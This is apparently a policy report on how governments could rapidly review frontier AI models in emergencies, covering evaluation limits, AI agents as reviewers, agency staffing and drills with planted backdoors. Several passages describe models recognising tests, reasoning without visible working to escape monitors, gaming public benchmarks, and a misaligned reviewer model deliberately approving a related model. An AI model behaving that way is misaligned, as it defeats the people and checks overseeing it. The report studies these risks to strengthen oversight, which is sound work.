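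An evaluation suite that sits in storage for a year may be nearly useless when an emergency comes, because models outgrow tests. Anthropic no longer runs many of its older automated tests of AI research skill, because recent models have beaten the best human scores on them. On its virology test, experts averaged 0.221 and Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58, so the human baseline no longer indicates how dangerous a further improvement would be. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) finds that abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. After testing Mythos 5, METR concluded that it would need harder tasks that were ready to run.

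Tasks can also leak into a model's training data once they or their answers are public, which may let the model score well without having the skill. Developers may also train for a well-known kind of test. METR thought this plausible when Mythos 5.1 did unusually well on METR's version of a public contest in training small language models quickly. Even an unpublished task may become less secret after one use, because the developer can see what reviewers send to a model on its servers. An agency would therefore need a reserve of unused tasks, but it would have no scores from older models on those tasks for comparison.

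Some models recognise when they are being tested. Anthropic used tools that read a model's internal activity to look for signs that it thought it was in a test and that this had shaped one of its choices. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, reports that an AI judge found such signs in 43% of the automated audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. The 43% figure does not show that the model behaved better because it suspected a test, and cheema objects that Anthropic did not report how much, or in which direction, the suspicion changed its behaviour. Reviewers need this information to judge how well good behaviour in a test predicts good behaviour in a hospital.

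The reasoning that models write down is also becoming less informative. Reviewers read it to find out why a model did something, but models can now do more of their thinking without writing it down. In tests by AISI, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved, with no written working, mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. Earlier models had managed only problems that would take about six minutes, according to the Chinese outlet 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). An OpenAI team that included Pachocki expects models to become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they grow more capable (*What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, 2026). Reviewers may have to run further experiments instead of quickly reading the reasoning, which would lengthen the analysis.

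*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that help monitors catch misbehaving models are weakening, some faster than AISI anticipated. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) bases this finding on the institute's own pre-release tests, so it applies directly to the kind of evidence an emergency review would use.

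Even a perfect suite covers only the dangers its designers thought of. The voluntary US framework measures hacking ability, for example, but a model could score low on that and still leave backdoors in the software it repairs. Officials could publish the list of dangers a suite covers, so that outsiders could point out gaps, while keeping the individual tasks secret.

Expert probing partly remedies this, but it also has limits. Mowshowitz doubts that Anthropic's biological exercises would reveal a sudden jump in ability before it happened, because someone may later find a way around the weaknesses that hold the models back today. Apollo Research (2026) points out that AI agents are hard to predict because they choose their own strategies and may act differently each time they do the same task.

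Rare behaviour poses a problem of numbers. If a model does something harmful with probability *p* in each run, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* independent runs is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

When Anthropic monitored its own staff's use of Mythos 5.1 before release, it found some kinds of unwanted behaviour in fewer than 0.01% of the responses it checked. At a rate of 0.01%, a test with 1,000 runs has about a 10% chance of showing the behaviour, and reviewers would need about 30,000 runs for a 95% chance. A few experts probing for a week could easily miss it, although they might find it sooner if they guessed which situations cause it.

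Ordinary use provides evidence that short tests cannot. Anthropic rated its evidence on the alignment of Mythos 5.1 as somewhat weaker than its evidence on Mythos 5, partly because its staff had used the newer model less. Gathering this evidence takes weeks of use, which an evaluation suite cannot shorten. An expedited review will therefore have less of it unless the developer was already using the model internally before the emergency.

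### Using AI agents as reviewers

AI agents already do part of this work. An AI model grades the answers in Anthropic's test of engineering faults, and automated audits of the company's models produced the transcripts behind cheema's figures. Agents can run thousands of conversations at once and summarise the results by morning. They could also adapt test software to a new model, which might shorten the two days the prepared agency spends on setup.

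AI agents are likely to be most useful where software can check the answer. An agent could write thousands of programs with known faults, and a computer could confirm that each program fails before the repair and works after it. It is harder to check whether an agent has thought of the right danger to test for, or has correctly explained an odd result. METR found that Mythos 5.1 was especially strong on tasks with clear measures of success, but below expert level on open-ended research and conceptual argument. Later models may close that gap, but until then human experts will have to choose many of the questions.

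Suppose agents did take over most of the expert probing and needed only two days, while the automated runs took three. The runs would then replace the probing on the critical path, and the review would take 1 + 2 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 9 days. Two of those nine days would go to analysis, where people have to decide whether to believe what the agents report.

Review is harder when the reviewing model is related to the model under review. Two models from one developer may share training data and methods, so the reviewer may miss a fault that it also has. It may also have learned to treat the same bad behaviour as acceptable. In the worst case, a misaligned reviewer could recognise a related model and deliberately approve it.

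Shared blind spots can make a second AI reviewer much less useful. Suppose each of two reviewers misses 10% of models that write backdoors. If their mistakes are independent, both will miss only 1% of such models, but if they always make the same mistakes, the pair will still miss 10%. An agency that assumed independence in the second case would underestimate the miss rate by a factor of ten.

Using an older model reduces some of these risks but not all. Anthropic's main system for checking its models' past activity used Claude Opus 4.8 when the company released Mythos 5.1. The company has had more time to learn an older model's faults, but the older model may share the newer one's blind spots and be less able to follow what the newer one does.

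A model from another developer would probably make mistakes that are more independent, but using it could expose secrets, and a company may refuse to let its unreleased model's answers pass through a competitor's servers. The agency could instead run a model with published weights on its own computers to keep the answers confidential, though that model might be a weaker reviewer. It could also measure how often each AI reviewer misses planted faults, and have human experts check a random sample of the cases the AI reviewers cleared as well as those they flagged. These checks need staff who know the tools well and can start on the first day.

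## Standing review teams and reserve staff

Few organisations employ people who could start reviewing a frontier model immediately. The main ones are CAISI and the NSA in the United States and AISI in Britain. Some nonprofits and companies also test models. All of them need the developer's consent to see a model before release, and none has the legal power to block its release.

### The reviewers available now

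CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in the US Commerce Department. By October 2026 it had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. It had 20 to 30 full-time employees in March, according to Mahmood's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* (2026), a brief for the America First Policy Institute. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, puts its budget at $10 million a year. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* gives about $15 million for this year because it includes half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a federal technology fund.

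CAISI's most useful asset in an emergency is probably its agreements with developers. The first two, with Anthropic and OpenAI, date from August 2024, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. CAISI has since renegotiated them, and in May 2026 it added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* says the agreements cover testing before and after release, including in classified environments. Developers often supply versions of their models with reduced safeguards or none. Experts from other agencies can join in through the TRAINS Taskforce, which gives CAISI a small pool of extra reviewers.

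By May, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. If it did nearly all of these after signing the first agreements, it averaged about two a month.

The NSA has a larger formal role: under Executive Order 14409, its director decides which models are capable enough to fall under the voluntary 30-day review. The agency's budget and staff numbers are secret, so outsiders can't tell how many models it could examine at once. The Congressional Research Service points out that the order relies on existing funds and leaves unclear what resources the new testing will get.

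AISI has £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff, and priority access to public computing facilities worth over £1.5 billion. Its budget is about six times CAISI's if the loan counts and about eight times if it doesn't. Like CAISI, it has no regulatory powers, but Transformer describes it as having more influence within its own government. Its chief technology officer also advises the prime minister on AI, and its interim director came from GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency.

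Transformer also notes that the safety reports for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models list several weaknesses that AISI found and none that CAISI found. This might reflect the difference in resources, but CAISI may have told the developers about problems privately or tested for different things.

METR, Apollo Research and SecureBio, all outside evaluators, have had early access to recent models, but each specialises in certain dangers. Private companies also build tests for the government. In October 2026 Scale AI published DualChem, a benchmark made in partnership with CAISI to help agencies judge the risks of models used in chemistry, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). An emergency team could use such a test without employing the chemists who wrote it, but it would still need someone who could interpret an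 odd result.

Secure computing power may be as scarce as people. According to Mahmood, the US military command for the Middle East acquired 28 advanced AI chips for classified work in 2025, and its chief data officer knew of no other part of the Defense Department with as much computing power for such work. Commercial data centres built that year routinely had tens of thousands of the same chips. If officials insisted on testing the patching model on classified computers, the automated tests could take far longer than on the developer's own servers.

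### Why a busy team is a slow team

A review team that is nearly always busy will have long delays, even if it can keep up with the work on average. A simple model of a queue shows why. Suppose models arrive at random times, one team reviews them one at a time in order of arrival, and the length of a review varies, with many short reviews and a few very long ones. Then:

average time from submission to decision = 1 / (capacity − arrivals)

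Capacity is the number of reviews the team could finish in a month if it always had work, and arrivals are the average number of models submitted per month. A team with a capacity of five takes an average of six days per review.

| Models arriving per month | Share of time the team is busy | Average time to a decision | Part of that spent waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 60% | 0.5 months | 0.3 months |
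| 4 | 80% | 1 month | 0.8 months |
| 4.8 | 96% | 5 months | 4.8 months |

The reviews themselves take six days on average in every row. The rest of the time is spent waiting, and it grows quickly because the team can't use idle days to review models that haven't arrived yet. If no model arrives in the first week of a month and three arrive in the second, the team still has all three to review. A team that is busy 60% of the time soon catches up, but one that is busy 96% of the time may still be catching up when the next group arrives.

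A little extra capacity helps a lot when a team is close to its limit. If 4.8 models arrive each month and the team raises its capacity from five reviews a month to six, the average time to a decision falls from five months to about 25 days.

The formula's five-month average at 4.8 arrivals would fall to about 2.6 months if every review took exactly six days. It is also a long-run average, which a new team would reach only after the queue had built up for some time. However, real releases probably bunch together more than random ones because competitors respond to each other, and this would raise the average. On 22 September 2026, for example, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, according to Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*.

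An agency could also move an emergency model to the front of the queue. The patching model would then wait about six days on average for the team to finish its current review, or not at all if the team dropped that review. This weakens the case for spare capacity, at least for a single emergency. But a war or a large cyberattack could produce requests for several models at once. Developers behind those models in the queue would wait even longer, and some would ask for waivers.

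A long queue would also undermine the fastest kind of emergency review, which relies on an earlier full review of the same model. If ordinary reviews are five months behind, the team may not yet have reviewed the model that hospitals urgently need.

### Calling up outside experts

Extra staff could increase a team's capacity when several models arrive together. The surge-capacity report co-written by the Institute for Law & AI has the most detailed plan for finding them. The report found that most American experts in AI security work outside the government. Even the faster federal hiring routes routinely take three to six months. A Secret clearance typically takes several months more, and clearance for the most sensitive material can take six months to over a year. An agency that began recruiting on the first day of the patching emergency would get its new reviewers long after the attack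 was over.

The authors make six recommendations, which address different parts of this delay.

| Recommendation | What it would shorten | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory of experts already in government | The search for cleared people in other agencies | Adds nobody new |
| National AI reserve corps | Hiring and clearance, both completed beforehand | Employers may need the same people in a crisis |
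| Contracts activated on demand | Hiring and negotiation | Large contracts take a long time to set up |
| Wider hiring powers | Legal obstacles to hiring from companies | Needs action by Congress or the federal personnel office |
| Faster clearances | Background checks | Non-citizens often remain ineligible |
| Better recruiters | The search for suitable candidates and their assessment | Must be in place well before the emergency |

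The reserve corps seems to be the only one of the six proposals that might largely solve the problem by itself. Reservists would keep their normal jobs, hold clearances in advance, train together regularly, and get pay and job protection like military reservists. In the patching example, the agency could spend the first day calling reservists instead of advertising for staff.

Some contracts could work almost as quickly. Under a "zero-hour" arrangement, the government pays experts a retainer to be available at once. It could also sign a framework contract with several organisations that employ cleared staff, then send them individual tasks as needed. An inventory of cleared specialists across agencies is the cheapest measure and may save the first few days, since officials might not otherwise know that another agency employs a cleared specialist in AI and biology.

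For clearances, the authors propose hiring more investigators, using temporary clearances more often, and having each agency accept clearances granted by others. They also want agencies to reconsider how far back they look for drug use, because past use can exclude otherwise suitable people. None of this would help much if the job required citizenship, because many AI experts in the United States are not citizens.

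No federal agency appears to have adopted the reserve corps. The closest programme is the US Tech Force, which the federal personnel office announced in December 2025. It places cohorts of 1,000 technologists in agencies for one or two years, and more than 35,000 people expressed interest in its first month, according to Mahmood. Executive Order 14409 required the personnel office to expand routes into the programme for cybersecurity specialists by 1 August 2026. But Tech Force fellows have ordinary full-time jobs, so in an emergency an agency would have to take them from other work.

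Mahmood wants Congress to add a Tech Force Reserve. Its members could work for the government for up to 130 days a year without leaving their private jobs, enough for each member to do ten 13-day reviews. Mahmood suggests $100 million to cover pay and clearances for a version at the Defense Department.

Such a reserve would suit some emergencies better than others. During an incident, a developer's own engineers may be the best people to explain why its model is failing, but they are much less suitable for deciding whether to release it. An engineer from a rival company would be independent of the developer, but would see its secrets and might gain if the release were refused. Many experts also hold shares or stock options in AI companies, and few would sell them to do several weeks of public service.

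A reserve for release reviews would therefore have to rely more on universities, nonprofits and government-funded research centres. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act lets agencies borrow staff from such institutions and share the cost, but not from for-profit companies. This restriction, one of the obstacles in the surge-capacity report, is less serious for release reviews because it mostly excludes people with a conflict of interest, whereas in incident response it excludes many of the most useful people.

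### The cost of spare capacity

Keeping enough reviewers on staff for the busiest month of the year would be expensive. Mahmood reports that median software engineers in the AI industry earn more than $500,000 a year, while most federal technical staff can't earn more than $195,200. Even if the government could match industry pay, 200 specialists would cost $100 million a year in salaries alone, ten times CAISI's annual budget. The surge-capacity report cites this problem as a reason to use reservists rather than a large permanent staff.

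Another objection to standing teams, besides cost, is that people who spend most of the year waiting for an emergency may lose their skills or leave. The surge-capacity report argues that the most current expertise is usually found among people who work on frontier models every day. Spare capacity is also easy to cut in a quiet year, as the fall in pandemic research funding suggests.

Staff can do other useful work when they have no models to review. In the queue example, a team that handles three models a month spends 60% of its time on reviews. It could use the other 40% to write new tests, re-examine models already on the market, or measure how often its methods miss planted faults. The team could drop this work for two weeks without much harm. Regular reviews would keep its members familiar with the tools and with the people at each developer, and the extra work would improve the next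 review. Uganda's vaccine researchers similarly kept their trial plan and training current between outbreaks.

AISI already combines testing with research on safeguards, control and alignment. CAISI tests models too, and the White House has also asked it to help with standards for secure data centres, study foreign AI projects and coordinate a hackathon. Mahmood concludes that CAISI has "more missions than people", so its staff may have little spare time. Other work gives an agency flexibility only if the agency can postpone it, and a manager who has promised another department a report by Friday may be unable to do so.

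Reservists can't fully replace a standing team because they need someone to give them access, explain the tests and check their first results. If a team of five suddenly receives 20 helpers, the five may spend the first few days teaching. The surge-capacity report proposes regular joint exercises to reduce this problem. A reservist who took part in one or two ordinary reviews each year would probably need even less help.

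### Independence from developers and from the government

A fast review is less valuable if nobody trusts the result. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that Executive Order 14409 gives the NSA's director too much control over the American process. The director has authority over both the standard for a covered frontier model and the decision on whether a particular model meets it. Because the standard is classified, few outsiders could notice an error. A badly chosen threshold could exempt a dangerous model from review.

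The federation wants the Defense Department to appoint outside assessors from federally funded research and development centres. These centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and part of the nonprofit MITRE, work mainly for the government under long-term contracts. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they would not depend on money from the companies whose models they assessed. Cleared federal agencies would still make the final decision. The government already approves cloud computing services in a similar way through its FedRAMP programme.

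The federation acknowledges that putting another organisation between the developer and the government would add time and cost, but considers this manageable because the centres already have secure facilities, technical staff and contracts with the department. The delay would depend on how the centres divided the work with the NSA. In the invented 13-day review, testing takes seven days. If the centres did the testing in place of the NSA, handing over the results might add a day or two. If the NSA then repeated all the tests, the review would take 20 days. They could avoid most of that delay if both tested at the same time and compared results at the end.

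The proposal would make reviewers more independent of developers than of the Defense Department. The NSA is part of the department, and the centres the federation names depend on the department's contracts. If the department wanted to use the patching model on its own networks, assessors might feel pressure to approve it in time to meet Hegseth's 30-day target.

A second proposal would partly avoid this. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* recommends a similar research centre for the Commerce Department, to provide objective analysis and fast technical help. The Commerce Department has its own interests, since it both promotes and restricts American exports. But if the NSA and a Commerce laboratory both examined a model, a mistake or political pressure in one department would be less likely to determine the result.

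Britain's AISI could offer a more independent second opinion, since it answers to a different government. It would add little time if it worked alongside the Americans. If each agency needed ten days and the British waited for the Americans to finish, the two reviews would take 20 days instead of ten.

### How quickly a review team can lose its position

CAISI's troubles in 2026 show that a government can weaken a review team without abolishing it. In April the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after Burns became the agency's head, partly because of the administration's hostility to Anthropic, according to Transformer. Burns's successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). In November CAISI still had no permanent leader, and the head of NIST was filling in.

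In June, administration officials told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while they put Executive Order 14409 into effect, according to a Wall Street Journal story relayed by Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. In a letter dated 26 June, Senator Ted Budd asked the White House to let CAISI keep working alongside the NSA and publish its research where possible (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). He argued that published findings help other researchers improve their tests, and that CAISI's reports had warned companies about security flaws in models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek.

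Transformer's sources say CAISI kept testing models after the order to pause. A team that can't publish may still stop a bad release if officials listen to it, but officials can ignore it more easily because nobody outside knows what it found. Transformer reports that CAISI apparently tested Anthropic's restricted models only days before the government took them offline in June, and that its results seem to have had little influence on the decision.

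Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, reported in October that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House. If CAISI still had 20 to 30 employees, that would be 10 to 15% of its staff. In November, ABC News reported, citing two former officials, that CAISI's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

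Some critics fear that the White House could alter or suppress findings to please the AI industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the agency more money and attention. Both could happen. Direct access to the president's staff would help a reviewer deliver an urgent warning, but would also make it easier for those staff to ask for a different answer.

The White House has also set up a Super Intelligence Force to lead its AI policy. According to Stan (2026), in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*, the force has no legal authority, and its leaders include Emil Michael, who oversees the Pentagon board that can waive testing rules. The Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) had already argued in June that agency cuts and the influence of outside interests were undermining trust in the government's ability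 to oversee AI.

AISI is larger and more stable, but American officials were able to interrupt its access to new models. In September 2026 the Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until US agencies had tested them, according to a Politico story relayed by Kelly. A senior official defended the request by saying "they're American companies", and said it was the policy for every new frontier model. The White House wanted to make sure American systems were secure before partners received the models, according to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026).

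The administration reversed the request within weeks. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), citing the Telegraph's report of 11 October, says that American developers may again give AISI models before release. AISI kept its money, staff and tests throughout, but they were of little use without access to those models. If the patching emergency had come in late September, Britain would have had to wait for the Americans, use the model without its own review, or go without it.

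Legislation could protect CAISI from some of this. A House committee advanced a bill on 25 June to establish the agency in law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Transformer reports that the bill would allow up to $20 million a year, the most a budget rule permitted, and would order a study of whether CAISI should leave NIST. A broader draft bill would authorise $100 million. A law would make the agency harder to abolish, but it wouldn't give AISI a right to American models or, by itself, make a president listen to the results.

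Charlie Bullock, a senior research fellow at the Institute for Law & AI, told Transformer that little may change until something frightening happens or people get hurt, when there might be a lot of interest in expanding CAISI. CAISI could then use new money to buy computing power within days, but hiring staff would take three to six months.

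## Drills for regulators and AI reviewers

An agency with reviewers, tests and contracts ready may still discover on the first day of an emergency that nobody knows who is allowed to call up its reserve staff. A drill can expose such problems earlier, and it exposes more of them when participants do more of the real work.

In a tabletop exercise, a facilitator describes a fictional emergency stage by stage, and officials explain what they would do. Tabletops are good at exposing confusion about authority. In the patching example, if two officials each think they have the final say on releasing the model, an hour's discussion will probably reveal it. Someone may also notice that a necessary form does not exist.

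But a tabletop exercise can't measure how long the work takes. If an official claims that reviewers can connect to the model within a day, the facilitator skips ahead a day and nobody checks. The exercise also can't show whether reviewers would miss a backdoor, because they have no model to test. To learn either, the agency has to carry out the whole review on a real model and time it.

A functional exercise falls between the two. Participants work at their own desks and send real messages but only pretend to treat patients or ship supplies.

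### Exercises with medicines regulators

CEPI, the vaccine funder behind the 100-day plan, runs tabletop exercises with medicines regulators. In *Rethinking regulation to face future pandemic threats*, Hacker and Batolar describe one about a fictional disease in rural India. The disease resembles Nipah, a virus that can cause fatal swelling of the brain. Five days after scientists identify the virus, the death toll is rising and the regulators have hours to decide on trial approvals, data sharing and vaccine imports.

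CEPI also scores regulators on a "readiness dashboard" of about 25 measures, each marked with a traffic-light colour. The measures include how flexible a country's laws are and whether its regulator can move an urgent application ahead of others. CEPI then uses the tabletop exercises to see how the regulators would respond to an outbreak.

An exercise in Rwanda showed that a small import-licence fee could add days to an approval. The importer needed an invoice, had to pay in advance, and needed a receipt from the manufacturer before the licence could be issued. The proposed solution was to waive the fee in emergencies, which would save time without removing any safety check. An AI agency might find similar delays in its own paperwork, such as a purchase order for extra computing power.

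Rwanda also offers the most encouraging case of a tabletop exercise followed by a real emergency. On 11 September 2024, more than 40 experts met in Kigali to discuss a fictional outbreak of a disease that caused severe bleeding. About two weeks later, the country had an outbreak of Marburg virus, a deadly relative of Ebola. Rwanda started a vaccine trial 10 days after declaring the outbreak. CEPI's *Preparedness in practice* (2025) partly credits the exercise, because officials used contacts they had made there.

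CEPI took part in both the exercise and the response, so it has an interest in this account. The Sabin Vaccine Institute also had experimental doses ready, and no exercise could have produced a trial in 10 days without them. The tabletop exercise probably saved time mainly by helping officials find the right people, whereas the Ugandan team that started its Sudan virus trial in four days had rehearsed the procedure itself.

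CEPI wants to move from tabletop exercises to functional ones and then to "live-fire" exercises, in which countries mobilise real resources. Its programme is still a pilot. In February 2026, South Korea's medicines regulator and disease control agency took part in a two-day tabletop exercise about a previously unknown virus, according to CEPI's *Korea runs landmark pandemic simulation exercise to strengthen outbreak readiness* (2026). Just over a week earlier, the International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat had called both systems for rapid activation and coordination between organisations "under-tested".

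### Cygnus and Crimson Contagion

Drills help only if somebody fixes the problems they reveal. Britain and the United States held large pandemic exercises in the years before Covid-19 but left many of the problems they found unsolved.

Over three days in October 2016, more than 950 people from British government departments, the health service, local emergency groups and prisons took part in Exercise Cygnus, responding to a fictional influenza pandemic in its seventh week. The pandemic affected up to half the population and could cause 200,000 to 400,000 excess deaths. Participants mostly worked from their normal offices and communicated in real time, but the planners had fixed the times of the four top-level crisis meetings, so the exercise couldn't show how long ministers would take to call one.

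Public Health England's *Exercise Cygnus Report* (2020), written in 2017, concluded that Britain's preparations were "currently not sufficient to cope with the extreme demands of a severe pandemic". Some plans mentioned in the national strategy no longer existed. Some organisations had nothing in writing and relied on staff memories of the 2009 swine flu pandemic. Hospitals planned to free beds by moving patients into social care, but local officials doubted that care services could cope.

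Ministers discussed the exercise in February 2017, and the government set up a board to improve its plans. But the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 report* found that nobody at the meeting had mentioned the exercise's main conclusion, that the country was not ready. The ministerial committee never met again. The new board did not meet for a year from November 2018, while officials prepared for a possible no-deal exit from the European Union. The inquiry thought the board would have missed its deadline even without this interruption.

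By June 2020, 14 of the 22 lessons from Exercise Cygnus were still incomplete. The UK Government's *About Exercise Cygnus* states that actions on all 22 "have been taken forward", which can also be true because taking an action forward does not mean completing it.

When Covid-19 arrived, Britain had to build mass testing and contact tracing from scratch. Completing the actions from the Cygnus exercise would not have solved this, because Cygnus began too late in its fictional pandemic for participants to practise stopping the virus early. Alice, a smaller exercise in 2016, was closer to what happened in 2020 because it concerned MERS, which is also caused by a coronavirus. It produced 12 actions, including work on quarantine and a plan to expand testing, but the health department never assigned them to anyone.

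The inquiry concluded that Britain would have been "far better prepared" if it had acted on its exercises. Oliver Dowden, a former Cabinet Office minister, told the inquiry that planning for a no-deal exit had also helped, because the government had recruited about 15,000 people whom it could move to the pandemic response. So some of the diverted effort was useful, but those recruits could not replace a testing system that nobody had built.

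The American drill, Crimson Contagion, began with tabletop exercises in January 2019 and ended with a four-day functional exercise in August. It involved 19 federal departments and agencies, 12 states and 87 hospitals, and its scenario was a new strain of bird flu that spread between people. According to HHS's *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise After-Action Report* (2020), the health department was supposed to lead the response but had no mechanism for assigning tasks to other departments, and it would immediately need more than $10 billion in new money. The country could not make enough masks, needles or vaccines for a severe pandemic.

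The functional exercise also exposed problems that participants might have missed in a discussion. The health department and the federal disaster agency used different information systems, which made it hard to keep a shared picture of events. Both sent briefings to the White House, and participants were unsure which were official.

The health department completed its report in January 2020, when Covid-19 was already spreading. In March, HuffPost, citing the New York Times, reported that the Trump administration had taken little action on many of the lessons. American hospitals ran short of masks that spring. Five months had been too short to build new mask factories, but officials could have used the time to decide which agency would brief the White House.

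GAO's *After-Action Findings and COVID-19 Response Revealed Opportunities to Strengthen Preparedness* (2021) counted 74 biological exercises involving more than one U.S. federal agency between 2009 and 2019. But the agencies did not routinely work together to track the results and find the causes of recurring problems. The auditors saw long-standing weaknesses again in the response to Covid-19.

The UK inquiry recommends publishing a report within three months of an exercise and an action plan within six, except where national security prevents it. The plan should specify each step and who will take it. An AI agency could also repeat the part of the drill that failed, since completing the planned steps may not have solved the problem.

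### AI crisis exercises so far

The first US federal tabletop exercise on an AI security incident took place in June 2024 at Microsoft's offices in Virginia. Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024) reports that officials did not disclose the scenario. The research organisation RAND has since run a series called Day After AGI, in which participants act as the president's senior national security advisers during an AI crisis.

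*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes three exercises with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each, 15 to 20 officials played cabinet members. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional AI model from a government-funded developer, for large-scale cyberattacks. Later, a competitor published the weights of an equally capable model with few safeguards, and the government lost the influence its funding had given it.

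The officials had no agreed threshold for a national crisis, so they spent time debating whether they were in one. They also had no reliable way to assess FlowGPT themselves and depended on its developer's account of the risks. Restricting the model would have meant admitting that the government had backed a dangerous product. A release gate could face all three problems, and discovering them in a tabletop exercise takes little effort. But nobody in these exercises had to test a model, so they show that governments lack reviewers but not how well reviewers would do.

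Curi (2026), in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt*, reported in October that executives at AI companies were also rehearsing the aftermath of a major AI incident. They focused on how the public and politicians would react, which is different from practising a safety review.

CNAS recommends regular tabletop exercises that include companies and nonprofits, along with a formal way to learn from real incidents. The Future Society, a nonprofit, works with officials to test how AI laws would hold up in a crisis. It points out that no US federal plan covers what to do when a model crosses a dangerous capability threshold. Several laws now require companies to report incidents, but these reports are of limited use if the agency that receives them has no plan for responding.

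### Which government capabilities need preparation

Before running a drill, a government needs to decide what to practise. Mengesha and colleagues tried out a method for deciding this in their proposal to prepare for many scenarios at once. They listed 65 government capabilities, such as cutting off access to a deployed model, and compared them with scenarios involving cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI and extreme concentration of power.

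For each scenario, the researchers asked whether a capability would be useful, whether anything could replace it, and whether a competent government could set it up in time without preparation. They rated only 13 of the 65 capabilities and judged that all but one of these generally needed preparation. Governments seemed better able to improvise against cyberattacks and biological threats than against loss of control. In some loss-of-control scenarios, 12 of the 13 capabilities had no substitute, so a government missing any one of those 12 might fail.

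The results are tentative. The research team assigned the ratings itself, rated no capability more than twice, and does not strongly stand by the numbers. The ratings for capabilities that no government has ever used are informed guesses. The team also assumed a generally competent government and did not examine what any particular country can do.

The pilot is more useful as a list of things to test than as a measure of readiness. It also suggests that choosing a lead institution for each kind of emergency before a crisis would be an inexpensive first step. A drill could then test those choices.

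### A full drill of a release gate

No one appears to have publicly documented a full emergency drill of an AI release gate. The drill design below uses the patching example and the invented 13-day review.

A small group of organisers, separate from the review team, prepares the model in secret. They might train it to repair software well but to leave a backdoor when it appears that nobody will inspect the code. They check that the flaw works, then give an outside auditor a sealed description of it, so that the auditor can later confirm that the organisers did not change the definition of success. They also prepare a similar model without the flaw, because otherwise a team that rejected every model would get a perfect score.

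The drill starts without warning on an ordinary working day, when the duty officer receives a timed request to review a model that hospitals urgently need. Organisers tell the participants that it is a drill, so that nobody alarms real hospitals, but do not tell them whether the model has a flaw. Slipping a flawed model into the team's ordinary work would be an even better test, because reviewers who know they are in a drill may look harder than usual. A few senior officials would then have to know about the test so that they could prevent a real release.

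The team then activates the contract, connects to the model, calls in reserve staff, and runs its tests, just as it would in an emergency. The organisers record when each step begins and ends, including nights spent waiting for a signature. If access takes four days instead of the planned one, the 13-day review will take at least 16, and the agency will know which step to fix.

Someone playing a minister calls regularly to ask for an answer. At the end of the drill, the official who would make the decision in a real emergency approves, restricts or refuses the model. That official must have the authority to refuse and must sign the decision personally. If a junior employee decides, the drill tests the reviewers but leaves out the person most likely to give in to pressure.

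The organisers then reveal whether the model had a flaw. They should count a flaw as caught only if the reviewers found it, or found clear evidence of the behaviour it causes. If the reviewers rejected the model because of an unrelated problem, the hospitals would have been safe this time, but the reviewers still missed the backdoor. If they found the backdoor and the official approved the model anyway, the decision was at fault, and more tests would not fix that.

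Finally, the agency publishes how long each step took, whether the reviewers caught the flaw, and what it will change. It can keep the details of the flaw secret so that it can use similar flaws in later drills. An agency may be reluctant to publish a failure, so it would be safer to let the outside auditor release the result.

A full drill occupies the team for about two weeks, and a developer would have to help if the organisers wanted to alter one of its models. The organisers could use a model with published weights instead, but they would learn less about gaining access to a developer's servers. The agency would also need a rule for abandoning the drill if a real emergency began.

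### How little ten successes prove

Even a perfect record in a few drills leaves a lot of doubt about how often reviewers miss flaws. Suppose the true miss rate is *p*, and each drill with a planted flaw is independent of the others. The chance that reviewers catch all *n* flaws is:

(1 − *p*)^*n*

To find the highest miss rate that is still plausible at the 95% confidence level, set this chance to 5% and solve for *p*:

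*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

In a drill with 10 flaws, reviewers who miss about 26% of flaws would still have a 5% chance of catching all ten. Reviewers who miss 10% would catch all ten about 35% of the time.

| Planted flaws, all caught | Highest plausible miss rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

If the reviewers miss just one flaw in ten, the highest plausible miss rate rises to about 39%.

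An agency that wanted to show a miss rate below 5% would need 59 successes in a row. At 13 days each, the drills would take one team 767 days, more than two years of continuous work. Over that time, the team's methods and the models would change, so the early results might no longer apply.
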